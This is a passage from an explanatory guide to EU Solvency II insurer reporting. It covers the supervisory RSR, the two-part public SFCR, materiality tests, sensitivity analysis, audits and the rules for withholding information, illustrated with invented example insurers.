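*Deferred taxes.* An insurer that loses 100 and pays tax at 25 per cent may save up to 25 in later tax, and the rules let it count this saving when it calculates its SCR. It saves the tax only if it earns enough taxable profit after the loss, which is far from certain for a company that has just lost much of its capital. The insurer therefore has to describe the assumptions behind its projected profits and test how changing them affects the result.

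Own funds can include expected profit in future premiums, which is profit on premiums that customers have not paid yet. If many customers cancel, the insurer never receives that profit. The public report gives only the total, while the RSR breaks it down by line of business and explains the calculation. From 2027, insurers must also report expected profit from future fees for managing customers' funds.

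*Long-term shares.* The reform introduces a lower capital charge for shares that an insurer can hold for five years, even under stress. An insurer that uses the lower charge must explain in the RSR how it meets the conditions. If these shares exceed 4 per cent of its total assets, or if it would breach the SCR without the lower charge, it must also quantify the charge's effect and state what it would do if it no longer met the conditions.

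An insurer with an internal model reports what caused the profits and losses in each major business unit and how the model's risk categories explain them. If a unit lost money for a reason that fits none of the categories, the model probably leaves out a risk. If the supervisor has required the insurer to estimate its SCR with the standard formula, the RSR also includes that estimate, which shows how much the model lowers the requirement.

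### Cross-references and board approval

Article 311 lets the insurer leave four kinds of information out of the RSR if the ORSA supervisory report already contains them: the projected capital requirements, the material risks outside the SCR, the stress tests and the foreseeable breaches. The exemption covers only "the same information", so the insurer should first check that the ORSA report is still current. If the board approved the ORSA in June and changed the business plan in November, the projections in the ORSA report are out of date, and the RSR needs new ones.

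EIOPA also allows cross-references more generally, but its draft sets two limits. A reference has to lead to the relevant information, such as a particular section and page of the ORSA report, rather than to the report as a whole. The insurer also may not refer to a document that it neither sends to the supervisor nor publishes. Internal audit's report on the wrong postcodes, for instance, would normally stay inside the company, so the insurer has to put the findings in the RSR itself.

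Too many references can make the report hard to use even if each one is correct. A supervisor who has to open three other documents to understand the capital plan may miss a contradiction between them. The RSR is easier to use if it states the main conclusion and key figures itself and refers to other documents for the method.

The board must approve the RSR and the annual templates before the insurer submits them. Either the board or the people who effectively run the company must approve the quarterly templates. The EIOPA draft drops the separate guideline on the insurer's reporting policy because the Directive already requires a written policy, but the old guideline is still a useful checklist. Under it, insurers were expected to name the people who draft and review each report, set a timetable, and explain how they check that the data are reliable, complete and consistent.

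Given these rules, staff should settle the business plan and the projections first, since several sections depend on them. The heads of risk management, compliance, internal audit and the actuarial function can then write the sections on their own work. Someone who wrote none of the sections should compare the finished text with the templates, the SFCR and the latest ORSA report before it goes to the board. The insurer then submits the report in a machine-readable form so that the supervisor can search the text and numbers.

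Directors need enough time to object to what they read. They may be the only people who see both a reassuring section on compliance and the audit finding that contradicts it. If they receive the report the day before the meeting, they are unlikely to notice the contradiction.

### How often insurers report, and what they send in between

Insurers must submit an RSR at least every three years. In a year without one, Article 312 requires the insurer to report any material changes that year from the information it last submitted, and to explain their causes and effects concisely. An insurer that submits a full RSR for 2027, for example, would report only material changes for 2028 and 2029, and submit its next full report for 2030. The shorter reports do not count as a change in the frequency of the RSR.

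Changes that seem immaterial each year can add up to a material one. Suppose the river valley accounts for 20 per cent of the insurer's home policies in the first year, 23 per cent in the second and 26 per cent in the third. Someone who compares each year only with the one before may decide each time that there is nothing to report. The insurer should also compare its position with the one in its last full RSR, because the total increase of 6 percentage points is much harder to dismiss.

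Under the 2015 guidelines, insurers should immediately notify the supervisor of any event that could materially change their business, governance, risks or solvency. EIOPA proposed deleting this guideline because it had added little in EIOPA's experience, and because the Directive already requires notification in many specific cases, such as deteriorating financial conditions. If an insurer faces an event outside those cases, such as the sudden resignation of most of its actuaries, it would be wise to inform the supervisor anyway. A supervisor that learns of the resignations months later may wonder what else the insurer has not reported.

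Supervisors can ask for the RSR more often than every three years, but the rules allow small and non-complex insurers a reduced frequency. Under Article 327b, the supervisor must also allow a reduced frequency for another insurer if it meets all of the following conditions:

- The supervisor concludes from its own review that the insurer can withstand current and future risks, does not need more frequent assessment, and is not under continuing measures for a material breach of the Directive.
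- The insurer does not have a complex business model.
- It stays within the limits on size.
- The supervisor has no unresolved material concerns about its governance.
- Its own funds exceed the SCR by an appropriate margin, taking account of the insurer's own target.
- The supervisor has no unresolved material concerns about the last RSR, and is satisfied with the SFCR and the templates.

The limits on size are EUR 12 billion in technical provisions for life insurance, EUR 2 billion in annual premiums for non-life insurance, and 5 per cent of the life or non-life market in the insurer's home country. The first two apply before any deduction for reinsurance. For an insurer that sells both types, the life limit applies only if life insurance makes up at least 20 per cent of its technical provisions, and the non-life limit only if non-life insurance makes up at least 40 per cent of its premiums.

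In a small country, an insurer will often reach the limit on market share first. A life insurer with technical provisions of EUR 800 million is far below the EUR 12 billion limit, but if all the life insurers in its country have EUR 10 billion between them, its share is 8 per cent and it fails the test. The supervisor may still approve a lower frequency for an insurer that exceeds the size limits if it concludes that the insurer's risk profile is sufficiently low, but the insurer must meet the other conditions.

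The Commission wanted a clear and exhaustive list so that supervisors would have fewer grounds for refusal, but it only partly succeeded. Read literally, the first condition requires an insurer to withstand *any* current or future risk. No company can do that, so supervisors will have to decide how much resilience is enough. The insurer in the example would probably fail on its original plan, but it might pass once it has shown that slower growth leaves it a comfortable margin.

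The conditions also affect how frank an insurer wants to be. If it reports a serious weakness in its governance, the supervisor may refuse a lower frequency or withdraw one it has already approved. But only *unresolved* concerns count, so an insurer risks less if it reports a weakness together with its solution.

Belonging to a group may reduce the benefit. The European Commission warns in the memorandum included in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) that a subsidiary allowed to report less often can still have to prepare the same information for its parent company, which reports more often. The Commission suggests that supervisors consider letting such a subsidiary send the group approximate figures.

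### The argument over the burden

The Commission's case for a shorter RSR goes back to a 2021 evaluation of Solvency II. According to the Commission's summary, the framework was broadly effective, but insurers faced unjustified reporting costs, and smaller insurers had benefited too little from the rules meant to lighten their load. The Commission has since decided to reduce the reporting burden by at least 25 per cent across all sectors, and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms, according to EIOPA's *Final report on supervisory reporting and public disclosure requirements under Solvency II* (2026). These targets cover reporting in general, so they do not show how much an insurer will save on the RSR.

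The argument about duplication is convincing for the four items that the ORSA report may already contain. Writing up the same stress test twice takes more work, and the two versions can contradict each other. The argument does not apply to internal audit findings, pay or compliance problems, which appear in neither the ORSA report nor the public one. The Commission has kept these items and added others, such as the information on long-term shares. The RSR will therefore probably shrink less than the word "simplification" suggests.

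Insurers have more reason to object to the projections than to any other part of the report. Projections take time to prepare and often turn out wrong, and a supervisor might treat a missed forecast as a broken promise. However, the older wording of Article 307, which appears in the UK's official collection of legislation under the title *Elements and contents*, already required insurers to report the investment performance they expected over the planning period and the assumptions behind it. An insurer also needs profit projections to forecast its own funds in the ORSA. If it uses the same projections in the RSR, the extra work should be modest. The objection is stronger when a supervisor wants more detail than the insurer's own board uses, because staff then produce forecasts that nobody in the company relies on.

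Supervisors can reduce the other danger by asking why a forecast was wrong before they criticise the insurer. If the insurer assumed interest rates of 3 per cent and they fell to 1 per cent, the error is weak evidence about how well it is managed. But a supervisor should doubt the next forecast from an insurer that has predicted a return to profit four years running and made a loss each time.

The United Kingdom, which kept the EU's rules when it left, has gone further and removed the RSR in its own reform. Without the report, a supervisor can still learn much about capital plans and stress tests from insurers' ORSA reports, and about results from the templates. But it needs another way to learn of audit findings, control failures and compliance problems. It could request this information from every insurer each year, which would bring back part of the reporting burden, or request it only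 when it suspects a problem, and may then learn of the problem late.

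## Preparing the public report for policyholders and for professionals

Policyholders depend on the public report, the SFCR. Until the two-part version for 2027 appears, they have to read the same document as investment analysts.

### Why one report became two

The old SFCR already had to include a clear and concise summary, as Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) explains, but many people who read or wrote it found this insufficient. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) lists their complaints. One respondent put the average length at over 100 pages. Others disliked the governance text, which insurers seemed to have copied from company handbooks, and the constant switching between accounting and Solvency II figures. Another blamed the rules for making the SFCR's structure similar to the RSR's, which filled the public report with subjects that mainly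 interest supervisors.

EIOPA considered leaving the public report unchanged but proposed separate content for policyholders instead. The European Commission explains the separation in the recitals of the 2026 regulation, writing that policyholders and professionals have different needs and expectations. Insurers must identify the two parts clearly and publish them together, so they can't release five reassuring pages for policyholders before the detailed part for professionals.

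The industry federation Insurance Europe claims in its *Response to EC Solvency II Better Regulation consultation* (2025) that the public hardly consults the SFCR, and uses this to argue for cutting the report further. But low readership of a 100-page report is weak evidence about how many people would read a five-page one.

### What policyholders must be told

Article 292 of the amended Delegated Regulation requires the policyholder part to begin with a notice about translations, followed by three sections.

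*Business and performance.* The insurer gives its name and legal form, its supervisor's name and contact details, its main shareholders, and the group it belongs to, if any. It reports significant events that materially affected its risks, and its overall underwriting and investment results in clear and simple terms. The insurer in the earlier example could write: "We earned 4 million euros from insurance this year, after claims and expenses." It should add that it earned 12 million the year before, although Article 292 does not ask for the previous year's result, because a customer who sees only a profit of 4 million will probably think that the year went well.

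The insurer must explain the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) and the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) in a prescribed text of about 130 words. The text is accurate, but it contains terms such as "going-concern basis" and "winding-up" that many customers won't know, and it omits how severe a loss the SCR is meant to cover. The insurer may add its own explanation, such as "We hold 150 euros of capital for every 100 euros that the SCR requires."

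The figures for two years come next. For the insurer in the example, they might be:

| EUR million | Previous year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible own funds | 144 | 150 |
| SCR | 90 | 100 |
| SCR ratio | 160% | 150% |
| MCR | 38 | 40 |
| MCR ratio | 379% | 375% |

Insurance Europe wanted insurers to publish only the ratios here, because it considered the rest too complex and irrelevant to policyholders. But the ratios alone would suggest that this insurer had lost capital. The amounts show that its capital grew, but its risks grew faster.

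The insurer also reports any breach of the SCR or the MCR during the year, or at the time of publication, with its cause, its consequences, the remedy and the remedy's effect. If the insurer's capital fell to 90 per cent of the SCR in June and it raised new capital in September, the year-end table would show no shortfall, and customers would learn of the breach only from this passage. In the professional part, insurers can leave out breaches of the SCR that are not significant, but they must state the maximum amount of the shortfall, which the policyholder part does not require.

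The last item in this section describes the material risks, how they changed, and what the insurer does about them. It might read: "Many of the homes we insure are in one river valley, so a single flood could lead to many claims at once. Climate change may make such floods more frequent. We have bought reinsurance, which means another company would pay part of these claims."

*Other material information.* The insurer must indicate whether it publishes the sustainability plans covered by EU accounting law, and link to them if it does. It can also use this section for facts that customers need but Article 292 does not list. In 2019, for example, EIOPA wanted policyholders to learn whether another company handled important work such as claims management, and in which country. The Commission left this out of Article 292, but a customer making a claim may care more about who handles it than about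 who owns the insurer.

### Keeping to five pages without leaving anything out

The policyholder part may not exceed five pages, and Article 292 bars insurers from omitting or abridging relevant information to stay within the limit. The European Commission also wants the text to be easy for a layperson to understand.

Most insurers should be able to keep to five pages, which hold about 2,000 words in a readable type size. The insurer in the example could use half a page for the language notice and company details, one page for events and results, one for capital, one and a half for risks and half a page for other information. That leaves half a page to explain a breach if there has been one.

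An insurer that has merged with a competitor, breached its SCR and entered three new markets in the same year will find it harder to keep the summary short. It can start by cutting everything Article 292 does not require, such as the chief executive's greeting and the company's history. It can also save space by putting shareholders and capital in a table and describing each risk together with the measures against it.

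Under Article 291, the insurer also applies the same materiality test as for the RSR, but it considers all the report's users, not only supervisors. It can therefore drop a minor currency exposure from its list of risks, but not its exposure in the river valley. In the policyholder part, it can't replace required information with a link, because the permission to link to other public reports covers only the professional part. It can link to further detail once the policyholder part has stated the essential facts.

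Smaller type and narrower margins would reduce the page count but make the report harder to read, which would defeat its purpose. If a complete and readable text still runs to six pages, one over the limit, the insurer should ask its supervisor what to do before publishing. The extra page would harm customers less than leaving out the explanation of a breach.

A good way to test the draft is to give it to someone who does not work in insurance and ask what could stop the company from paying its claims. If they can't answer, the text needs more work even if it meets every requirement in Article 292.

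### What the professional part contains

Articles 293 to 297a cover the professional part, and insurers add data tables to it where appropriate. EIOPA's *Final report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026) gives some further detail, although it cuts the number of guidelines on the SFCR and the RSR from 39 to 22.

Results appear next to those of the previous year, so an analyst can see the fall from 12 to 4. In the governance section, the insurer describes its board, its key functions, the principles of its pay policy and its material transactions with shareholders and directors. In later years it may report only material changes to its board and key functions, so a new reader may need an older edition to understand how the company is run. The insurer must also name the companies that do its critical or important outsourced work and the countries where they are located.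 If forty insurers depend on the same cloud provider, analysts can find this out only if the insurers name it. Insurance Europe argued, however, that readers of the SFCR do not need these names and that publishing them may be inappropriate.

The valuation section covers the methods and main assumptions used to value each material class of assets and liabilities, and the reasons for any material differences from the financial statements. For technical provisions, the insurer reports the best estimate and the risk margin separately for each material line of business and describes how uncertain the value is. In the example, an analyst would see a best estimate of 760 and a risk margin of 40.

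The insurer must also quantify the effect of certain adjustments. One is the *volatility adjustment*, which raises the interest rate used to value obligations so that short-term market swings affect the solvency ratio less. A higher rate lowers the present value of the obligations. If the technical provisions of 800 would be 815 without the adjustment, own funds would be 135 and the SCR ratio 135 per cent, assuming an unchanged SCR. Insurance Europe fears that the public will treat the lower figure as a "shadow SCR" and ignore an adjustment that the law allows. An insurer can reduce this risk by explaining the adjustment's purpose beside the figure. The figure is worth publishing because it shows how much the insurer depends on the adjustment. An insurer whose ratio would fall from 150 to 145 per cent without it depends on it much less than one whose ratio would fall from 150 to 105.

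The insurer reports its own funds by *tier*, a classification based on how well each item absorbs losses, and gives the figures for covering the SCR for both years. It also explains significant changes, such as issuing new shares or redeeming old ones. If the 20 of preference shares in the example belonged to tier 2, an analyst would see 130 in tier 1 and 20 in tier 2, but would not see the plan to redeem the preference shares.

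The SCR appears by risk. With the standard formula, the figures for the insurer in the example might be:

| Risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| Non-life underwriting | 60 |
| Investments (market risk) | 45 |
| Default of counterparties | 10 |
| Operational risk | 8 |
| Reduction because not all losses occur together | −23 |
| SCR | 100 |

Insurance Europe had asked the Commission to specify whether insurers should publish each risk on its own, as in this table, or its contribution after the reduction. The adopted text doesn't specify this, so insurers should label which figure they publish. Otherwise an analyst could compare one company's 60 with another's 45 and find a difference that comes only from the presentation.

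An insurer that uses an internal model describes the model's purposes, scope and methods in its public report, and explains how the model differs from the standard formula for each type of risk. EIOPA also expects the insurer to explain how it validates the model and how the board and committees oversee it. But the report need not include the SCR that the standard formula would give, so analysts may be unable to tell how much capital the model saves.

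Insurers also describe their material risk concentrations, the techniques they use to reduce risks, and how they determined their overall solvency needs. An insurer could read the requirement on solvency needs as covering only the method, not the amount. The insurer in the example could explain that it wants a good credit rating without ever publishing its figure of 130.

Under Article 297a, insurers disclose parts of their plans for managing sustainability risks, with quantifiable targets where relevant, and whether they have a material exposure to climate change. The industry wanted to remove most of these disclosures, arguing that the ORSA and corporate sustainability reports already cover them. The ORSA report is confidential, so it can't replace a public statement. The overlap with sustainability reports is a better objection, but Article 290 allows insurers to link to other public reports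 that are at least as detailed, which should avoid most of the extra work.

### The dispute over sensitivity analysis

A solvency ratio describes an insurer's position on one day. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how far the ratio would move if, for example, share prices fell. Suppose two insurers each have own funds of 150 and an SCR of 100, so both have a ratio of 150 per cent. One holds 40 in shares and the other 120. If shares lose a quarter of their value, the first insurer's ratio falls to 140 per cent and the second's to 120 per cent, ignoring tax and any change in the SCR.

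EIOPA found in 2017 that readers could not compare insurers' sensitivity analyses. Two years later EIOPA proposed 13 standard tests:

- rises and falls of 25 per cent in shares and in property;
- rises and falls of half a percentage point in interest rates, and in the spreads on government and corporate bonds (the extra interest they pay over a risk-free rate);
- increases of 10 per cent in expenses, in the ratio of claims to premiums, and in the rate at which customers cancel.

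The Commission's draft of July 2025 also prescribed eight scenarios. Insurance Europe objected that they went far beyond the Directive, were arbitrary, and would take considerable effort without helping insurers manage their risks. It considered upward shocks to shares and property irrelevant, and feared that publishing the results would in effect create another capital requirement.

Its best argument was that the draft's test would exaggerate the damage from wider bond spreads, because it told insurers to hold the volatility adjustment constant when spreads changed. Wider spreads reduce the value of an insurer's bonds, but they also increase the adjustment, which reduces the value of the insurer's obligations.

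The other objections are less convincing. Outsiders need standard tests to compare companies, whether or not the insurer's own risk managers find them useful. Investors might well put pressure on an insurer whose ratio would fall to 95 per cent in a test, but the supervisor could not treat the result as a breach of the SCR. Because capital plans stay confidential, sensitivity analysis is one of the few ways for the public to learn how fragile an insurer's position is, and it does not reveal the company's strategy to competitors.

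The Commission dropped the list. Article 297 now requires insurers to describe the methods, assumptions and outcome for material risks and events, but lets them choose the tests. Insurance Europe's *Proposed amendments to Solvency II rules improve conditions for investment and competitiveness* (2025) welcomed the adopted text as a whole for easing some of the burdens in the draft. However, one insurer may now test a 10 per cent fall in share prices and another a 40 per cent fall. A short list of downward shocks, with the volatility adjustment allowed to change, would have answered the strongest objections and kept the results comparable. Insurers can still use EIOPA's 2019 figures and add tests that suit their own risks.

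It is also unclear which insurers have to publish the analysis. Article 51 of the amended Directive requires information on risk sensitivity from insurers "relevant for the stability of the financial systems in the Union", while Article 297 of the Delegated Regulation contains no such limit. EIOPA (2026) received question 3546 about this in April 2026 and forwarded it to the Commission. In its July report, EIOPA refers to its existing criteria for identifying the insurers that Article 51 covers, but does not explain what Article 297 means for the others. The narrower reading seems more natural, because a delegated regulation should fill in a directive's details, not widen its scope. Until the Commission answers, however, an insurer outside the criteria would be safer publishing a short analysis.

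### Links, translations and updates

In the professional part, an insurer may link to another public report instead of repeating information, if that report covers the same period with at least equal scope and detail. The insurer must specify the section and page and keep the link working for at least five years. Website redesigns can easily break these links, so someone should keep a list of them and test them after every redesign.

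Both parts of the SFCR must be easy to find on the insurer's website and stay there for at least five years. An insurer without a website may use its trade association's, if the association agrees. Otherwise, it must send an electronic copy to anyone who asks during those five years, within 10 working days of the request.

The same 10 days apply to translations. A policyholder who bought a policy from an insurer in another member state may request the policyholder part in an official language of their own country, unless that version is already online. The insurer may use machine translation if it tells the customer, and the European Commission does not want to require certified translations. Insurers should still copy the prescribed text on the SCR and the MCR from the official version of the regulation in that language. Someone who knows insurance should also check the passage on breaches,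 because one wrong word could make a past shortfall look current.

Article 302 requires an updated report as soon as possible after a major development that significantly affects the relevance of the old one. The new report carries the date of the update and replaces the old one. Suppose the insurer in the example publishes a ratio of 150 per cent in May, then suffers the loss of 60 in July, which reduces the ratio to 90 per cent. A customer who reads the old report in August would be badly misled. Article 54 of the Directive is stricter for serious breaches and can require the insurer to disclose the shortfall immediately.

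It is harder to judge whether a smaller loss counts as a major development, and in 2019 EIOPA considered that the rules needed to explain the term more clearly. An insurer could set its own threshold in advance, as it can for extra ORSAs, and treat any fall below a stated ratio as a reason to update the report. The updated report should begin with a short list of changes, because the old version may no longer be on the website for comparison.

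### The balance-sheet audit and the exemptions

National rules on auditing the public figures have varied widely. In 2019 EIOPA counted eight member states that required no audit of Solvency II figures and 17 that required one. The audit covered only the balance sheet in three of the 17. In the other 14 it also covered the capital requirements and own funds, though some of these states made exceptions for small insurers or internal models.

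Consumer groups and other users told EIOPA that they had found many mistakes in the published tables and that an audit would have prevented them. Insurers replied that audits were expensive, duplicated the supervisor's work and took two or three weeks of the time available for reporting. Some small insurers nevertheless valued the reassurance that an audit gave their boards.

The new Article 51a of the Directive makes an external audit of the solvency balance sheet the common minimum. In the example, the auditor would check the assets of 1,000, the technical provisions of 800 and the other liabilities of 50, and therefore the remaining 150. The SCR of 100 is not on the balance sheet, so unless national law requires more, the audit covers most of what goes into the numerator of the solvency ratio but not the denominator.

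The professional part must name the auditor and describe the scope of the audit. The policyholder part does not have to mention either, and a customer who hears that the report is "audited" may assume the audit covered the solvency ratio. One sentence in the policyholder part on what the auditor checked would prevent this misunderstanding.

Small and non-complex insurers and *captives*, which companies set up to insure their own risks, are exempt from the common audit requirement, though national law may still require an audit. They also have lighter publication duties. A small and non-complex insurer may limit the professional part to quantitative data if it publishes a full report every three years. A captive may leave out the policyholder part if it meets conditions designed to ensure that it insures essentially only its own group. This makes sense because the parent company can ask its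 subsidiary about its finances directly. A small insurer's customers can't do that, and in two years out of three they may find few explanations beyond the five-page policyholder part.

### Dividing an old report between the new parts

An insurer preparing its first two-part report can start with its last single SFCR and sort the passages. For the insurer in the example, the result might look like this:

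| Passage in the old report | Policyholder part | Professional part |
|---|---|---|
| SCR ratio of 150 per cent | Ratio and amounts for two years | The same, with own funds by tier |
| Fall in the underwriting result from 12 to 4 | This year's result; the comparison is optional | Both years |
| Board committees and pay policy | Left out | Principles and structure |
| Technical provisions of 800 | Left out | Best estimate, risk margin, methods and uncertainty |
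| Houses in the river valley | The risk and the reinsurance, in plain words | The concentration, and the SCR by risk |
| Effect of a fall in share prices | Left out | Method, assumptions and outcome, if required |

A customer who reads the five pages learns that the insurer has more capital than the law requires, that its ratio has fallen, and that a flood is its main danger. The customer can't tell whether the estimate behind the 800 is sound. An analyst can at least use the public table of past non-life claims to check roughly whether earlier estimates were too low, although the table is not split by line of business.

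The insurer does not have to tell either reader that its original growth plan threatened its capital, or mention the wrong postcodes. An attentive analyst might notice that the SCR is growing faster than own funds and suspect the problem with the growth plan, but nobody could detect the postcode errors from the published figures.

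## Deciding which report a piece of information goes into

Most facts about an insurer could go into more than one report. A flood risk, for example, concerns customers, analysts and the supervisor, but they need different amounts of detail, and some of that detail could help a competitor. No article contains a rule for sorting information between the reports. The law lists the contents of each report separately, so the insurer has to compare the lists to work out what belongs where.

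Lowland, a new invented insurer, illustrates the boundaries between the reports. It sells home insurance in a low-lying region. It has own funds of 180, an SCR of 100 and an MCR of 40, with all amounts here in millions of euros. It puts its overall solvency needs at 130 because the standard formula understates the capital it needs for flood risk by 30, after allowing for the chance that not all losses occur together. In its ORSA, Lowland also tests a two-year scenario in which a flood costs it 45, falling share prices cost it 20 and it retains no profit. By the end of the second year, its own funds would fall to 115, while growth would raise its SCR to 120.

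### Five questions

Taken together, the articles suggest that an insurer should ask the following questions about each piece of information:

1. Is it material, and to whom? The insurer can leave out anything that could not influence a reader's judgement, apart from items that every report must contain, such as the company's name.
2. Does it describe the past year or the insurer's plans? Results and year-end figures mostly go into the SFCR. Projections and intentions mostly go into the RSR or the ORSA supervisory report.
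3. Would a layperson need it? If so, it goes into the policyholder part in plain words, and any further detail goes into the professional part.
4. Is it already in the ORSA supervisory report? If so, the insurer may be able to leave it out of the RSR.
5. Has the supervisor allowed the insurer not to publish it? If so, it moves from the SFCR to the RSR.

The decision whether to withhold information comes last because it only matters for information that would otherwise be public. An insurer that started by listing what it preferred not to publish would probably find reasons to withhold most of it.

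### Materiality for the public and for the supervisor

In the European Commission's amended regulation, the materiality test for the RSR (Article 305) is whether information could influence the supervisor's judgement only. For the SFCR (Article 291), the test is whether it could influence the judgement of any of the report's users, "including the supervisory authorities".

The definition of material information causes a problem because it includes information that could influence a supervisor. Suppose Lowland's internal auditors discover that nobody has tested the backups of its claims records for two years. The finding belongs in the RSR, which has a section on internal audit. But Article 294 also requires the SFCR to include any other material information about governance, and the untested backups could influence a supervisor. Read literally, the definition and Article 294 would make Lowland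 publish the finding, along with most of the RSR's confidential governance section.

The Commission probably did not intend this, since it gave internal audit a heading in the RSR but not in the SFCR. A better test is whether leaving the finding out of the SFCR could mislead customers or analysts, since supervisors can read about the backups in the RSR.

The finding can still affect what Lowland publishes. If poor records make its estimate of future claims less certain, Article 296 requires Lowland to describe that uncertainty in the professional part. It would describe the backups only to the supervisor.

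### The past year and the insurer's plans

The articles on the SFCR mostly refer to the "reporting period", while those on the RSR often refer to the "business planning time period". However, the professional part of the SFCR also includes insurers' objectives for managing own funds, their planning horizon and their sustainability targets. An insurer that still uses transitional measures, which temporarily ease the move from the pre-2016 rules, must also publish its prospects of managing without them.

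Decisions are hard to assign to a report because the insurer makes them in one year and they take effect in another. Suppose Lowland's board decides in December to stop selling policies in the lowest-lying district from April. Article 292 requires the policyholder part to cover significant developments during the year that have a material impact on the insurer's risks. At the end of December, Lowland still has all its policies in the district and could reverse the decision, so it can reasonably treat the decision as a plan and report it in the RSR. If it had signed a contract to sell those policies to another insurer, it could no longer easily reverse the decision and should tell customers about it in the SFCR.

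Sensitivity analysis is harder to assign to a report because it starts from the year-end balance sheet and adds a hypothetical event. Insurers publish its results under Article 297 but give their stress tests only to the supervisor, even though both may cover the same event, such as a flood.

Suppose Lowland publishes the effect of each loss from its stress test separately. The flood loss of 45 reduces its SCR ratio from 180 to 135 per cent, and the fall in share prices reduces it from 180 to 160 per cent. An analyst can subtract both losses from own funds of 180 and get 115, the same figure as in the confidential test. Dividing by the published SCR of 100 gives a ratio of 115 per cent. But the analyst can't calculate the test's actual result of 96 per cent, because it uses an SCR of 120, which depends on a growth plan that Lowland has not published.

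Lowland breaks no rule if the two analyses overlap, since the duty of secrecy does not apply to it. But it has good reason to protect its growth plan, which competitors could use, and it does this by applying each loss to the year-end figures. It should not hide the overlap by choosing a much milder flood for the public analysis. A flood that costs 10 would leave the ratio at 170 per cent, and readers would probably conclude that floods hardly threaten the company. If Lowland publishes a milder test, it should state how often it expects a flood of that size.

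### What a layperson needs to know

A technical fact can still matter to a customer, as the standard formula's error of 30 does. A customer who reads that Lowland's SCR ratio is 180 per cent will probably think that Lowland has 80 per cent more capital than its risks require. Measured against Lowland's own estimate of its needs, the ratio is 180 / 130, or 138 per cent.

The prescribed explanation of the SCR adds to the confusion. Lowland must tell customers that the SCR "should deliver" enough capital to absorb significant unforeseen losses over one year, even though it has concluded in its ORSA that 100 is not enough. It can add its own explanation: "The SCR does not fully reflect the risk of flooding where most of our customers live. We therefore aim to hold more capital than the SCR requires."

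Article 292 requires a description of all material risks, although it does not explicitly require this explanation. Knowing about the gap could change how a customer judges the ratio, so Lowland should include the explanation but leave out the calculation.

The rules for the professional part of the report are weaker on this point. Article 297 requires a description of the material risks that the SCR *captures*. Annex XX, which sets the reports' headings, gives the professional part a heading for material risks that the SCR does not capture, but no paragraph of Article 297 specifies what to write under it. Lowland should still describe the gap there, because Article 297 also requires any other material information about the insurer's risks. That requirement makes it hard to argue that an insurer has to tell its customers about such a risk but not analysts.

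### What the ORSA supervisory report already covers

Article 311 lets an insurer leave four items out of the RSR if the ORSA supervisory report contains them. But Article 306, as reproduced in EIOPA's rulebook, does not let the insurer shorten the ORSA report just because the RSR covers the same subject.

The exemption covers the expected SCR but not the expected own funds, which the RSR must always give, including under stress. Lowland could therefore give its stressed own funds of 115 in the RSR and the SCR of 120 only in the ORSA report. The supervisor would then need both documents to see that Lowland's own funds would fall below its SCR under stress. Repeating the SCR in the RSR is well worth the extra line because it shows the shortfall in one document.

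The reform removes another repetition. Under the old Article 304, which EIOPA also reproduces, the RSR had to begin with a summary that included information on the ORSA, so a supervisor could read about the ORSA there, in the governance section and in the ORSA report. But the summary also listed the year's material changes in one place. From 2027, insurers have to provide an account of these changes only in years without a full RSR. Lowland could usefully keep a one-page list of changes in full-RSR years too.

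Some duplication between the RSR and the SFCR remains. Articles 294 and 308 use almost identical words to require a description of the board and its committees, and no clause removes either requirement. Insurers can limit the work by writing the public description first and referring to it in the RSR. They cannot do the reverse, because the public has no access to the RSR.

### What the public learns of the ORSA

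The ORSA supervisory report is confidential, but insurers publish some of the assessment in the professional part of the SFCR, including the method they use to determine overall solvency needs and any material exposure to climate change. The SFCR's sensitivity analysis may also use some of the ORSA scenarios.

The public does not see the stress tests, the projections or the comparison of overall solvency needs with the SCR. Analysts would benefit from that comparison, since Lowland looks less secure with a ratio of 138 per cent than with one of 180. But an insurer that had to publish its own estimate would have a reason to keep it low, because competitors and rating agencies would see it. An insurer with a cautious estimate could look weaker than one that had barely examined its risks.

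This is a good argument for keeping the amount confidential, but a weaker one for hiding that it exceeds the SCR. Lowland could write that flood risk makes its needs higher than the SCR, without giving a figure. Analysts would then know that the SCR ratio overstates Lowland's financial strength, and Lowland's staff would feel less pressure over the exact estimate.

### Withholding information from the public report

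Under Article 53 of the 2009 Directive, an insurer needs its supervisor's permission to leave required information out of the SFCR. The grounds for permission are that publication would give competitors a significant undue advantage, or that the insurer has a duty of secrecy or confidentiality to policyholders or other counterparties. The insurer must state in the SFCR that it has withheld information and explain why.

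Article 304 then requires the insurer to include the withheld information in the RSR. Suppose Lowland's claims system runs on the servers of a cloud company whose contract forbids Lowland to name it. Article 294 requires the names of companies that do important outsourced work, so Lowland asks the supervisor for permission, citing the contract. If the supervisor agrees, the process continues as follows:

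- In the professional part, Lowland describes the outsourced work and states that it has withheld the name because of a confidentiality clause.
- In the RSR, it gives the name under the heading on outsourcing.
- When the reason no longer applies, for example because a new contract has no such clause, the permission lapses and Lowland publishes the name.

Without Article 304, the name might be missing from the RSR too. That report's ordinary list of contents covers the outsourcing policy and the people responsible for outsourced key functions, but not the names of all important service providers.

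An insurer could abuse the second ground by asking its suppliers for confidentiality clauses, so a supervisor should ask who wanted the clause and whether the supplier would agree to drop it. Lowland might abuse the first ground by arguing that news of its flood risk would send customers to competitors. But the report is meant to let customers judge the insurer, so competitors don't gain an *undue* advantage when customers leave because they understand the risk.

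The 2009 Directive does not allow insurers to withhold information on capital management. That information covers the amount and quality of own funds, the SCR and the MCR, the main differences between an internal model and the standard formula, and any breach of the MCR or significant breach of the SCR. Lowland therefore cannot withhold its own funds (180), SCR (100) or MCR (40). The amended regulation puts capital management and risk profile in the same article, so an insurer that wants to withhold a sensitivity result, which is part of the risk profile, should ask its supervisor whether the prohibition covers that result.

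A few exceptions do not need permission. For instance, an insurer with *ancillary own funds*, capital that others have promised but not yet paid, must normally name the counterparties that promised it. Article 297 lets the insurer leave out the names if publishing them is impracticable or legally impossible, or if the counterparties are not material.

Article 304 also leaves gaps. It covers only information withheld under Articles 293 to 297, which do not include the policyholder part or the information on sustainability. Omitting the policyholder part matters little because the professional part repeats most of the same facts in more detail. Timing is a bigger problem because the SFCR appears more often than the RSR. If Lowland submits an RSR for 2027 and first withholds the cloud company's name in 2028, there is no RSR that year to put it in. In such a year, Lowland has to report only *material*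 changes to the supervisor, but it should add the name to that report without debating whether it is material.

### Headings and templates

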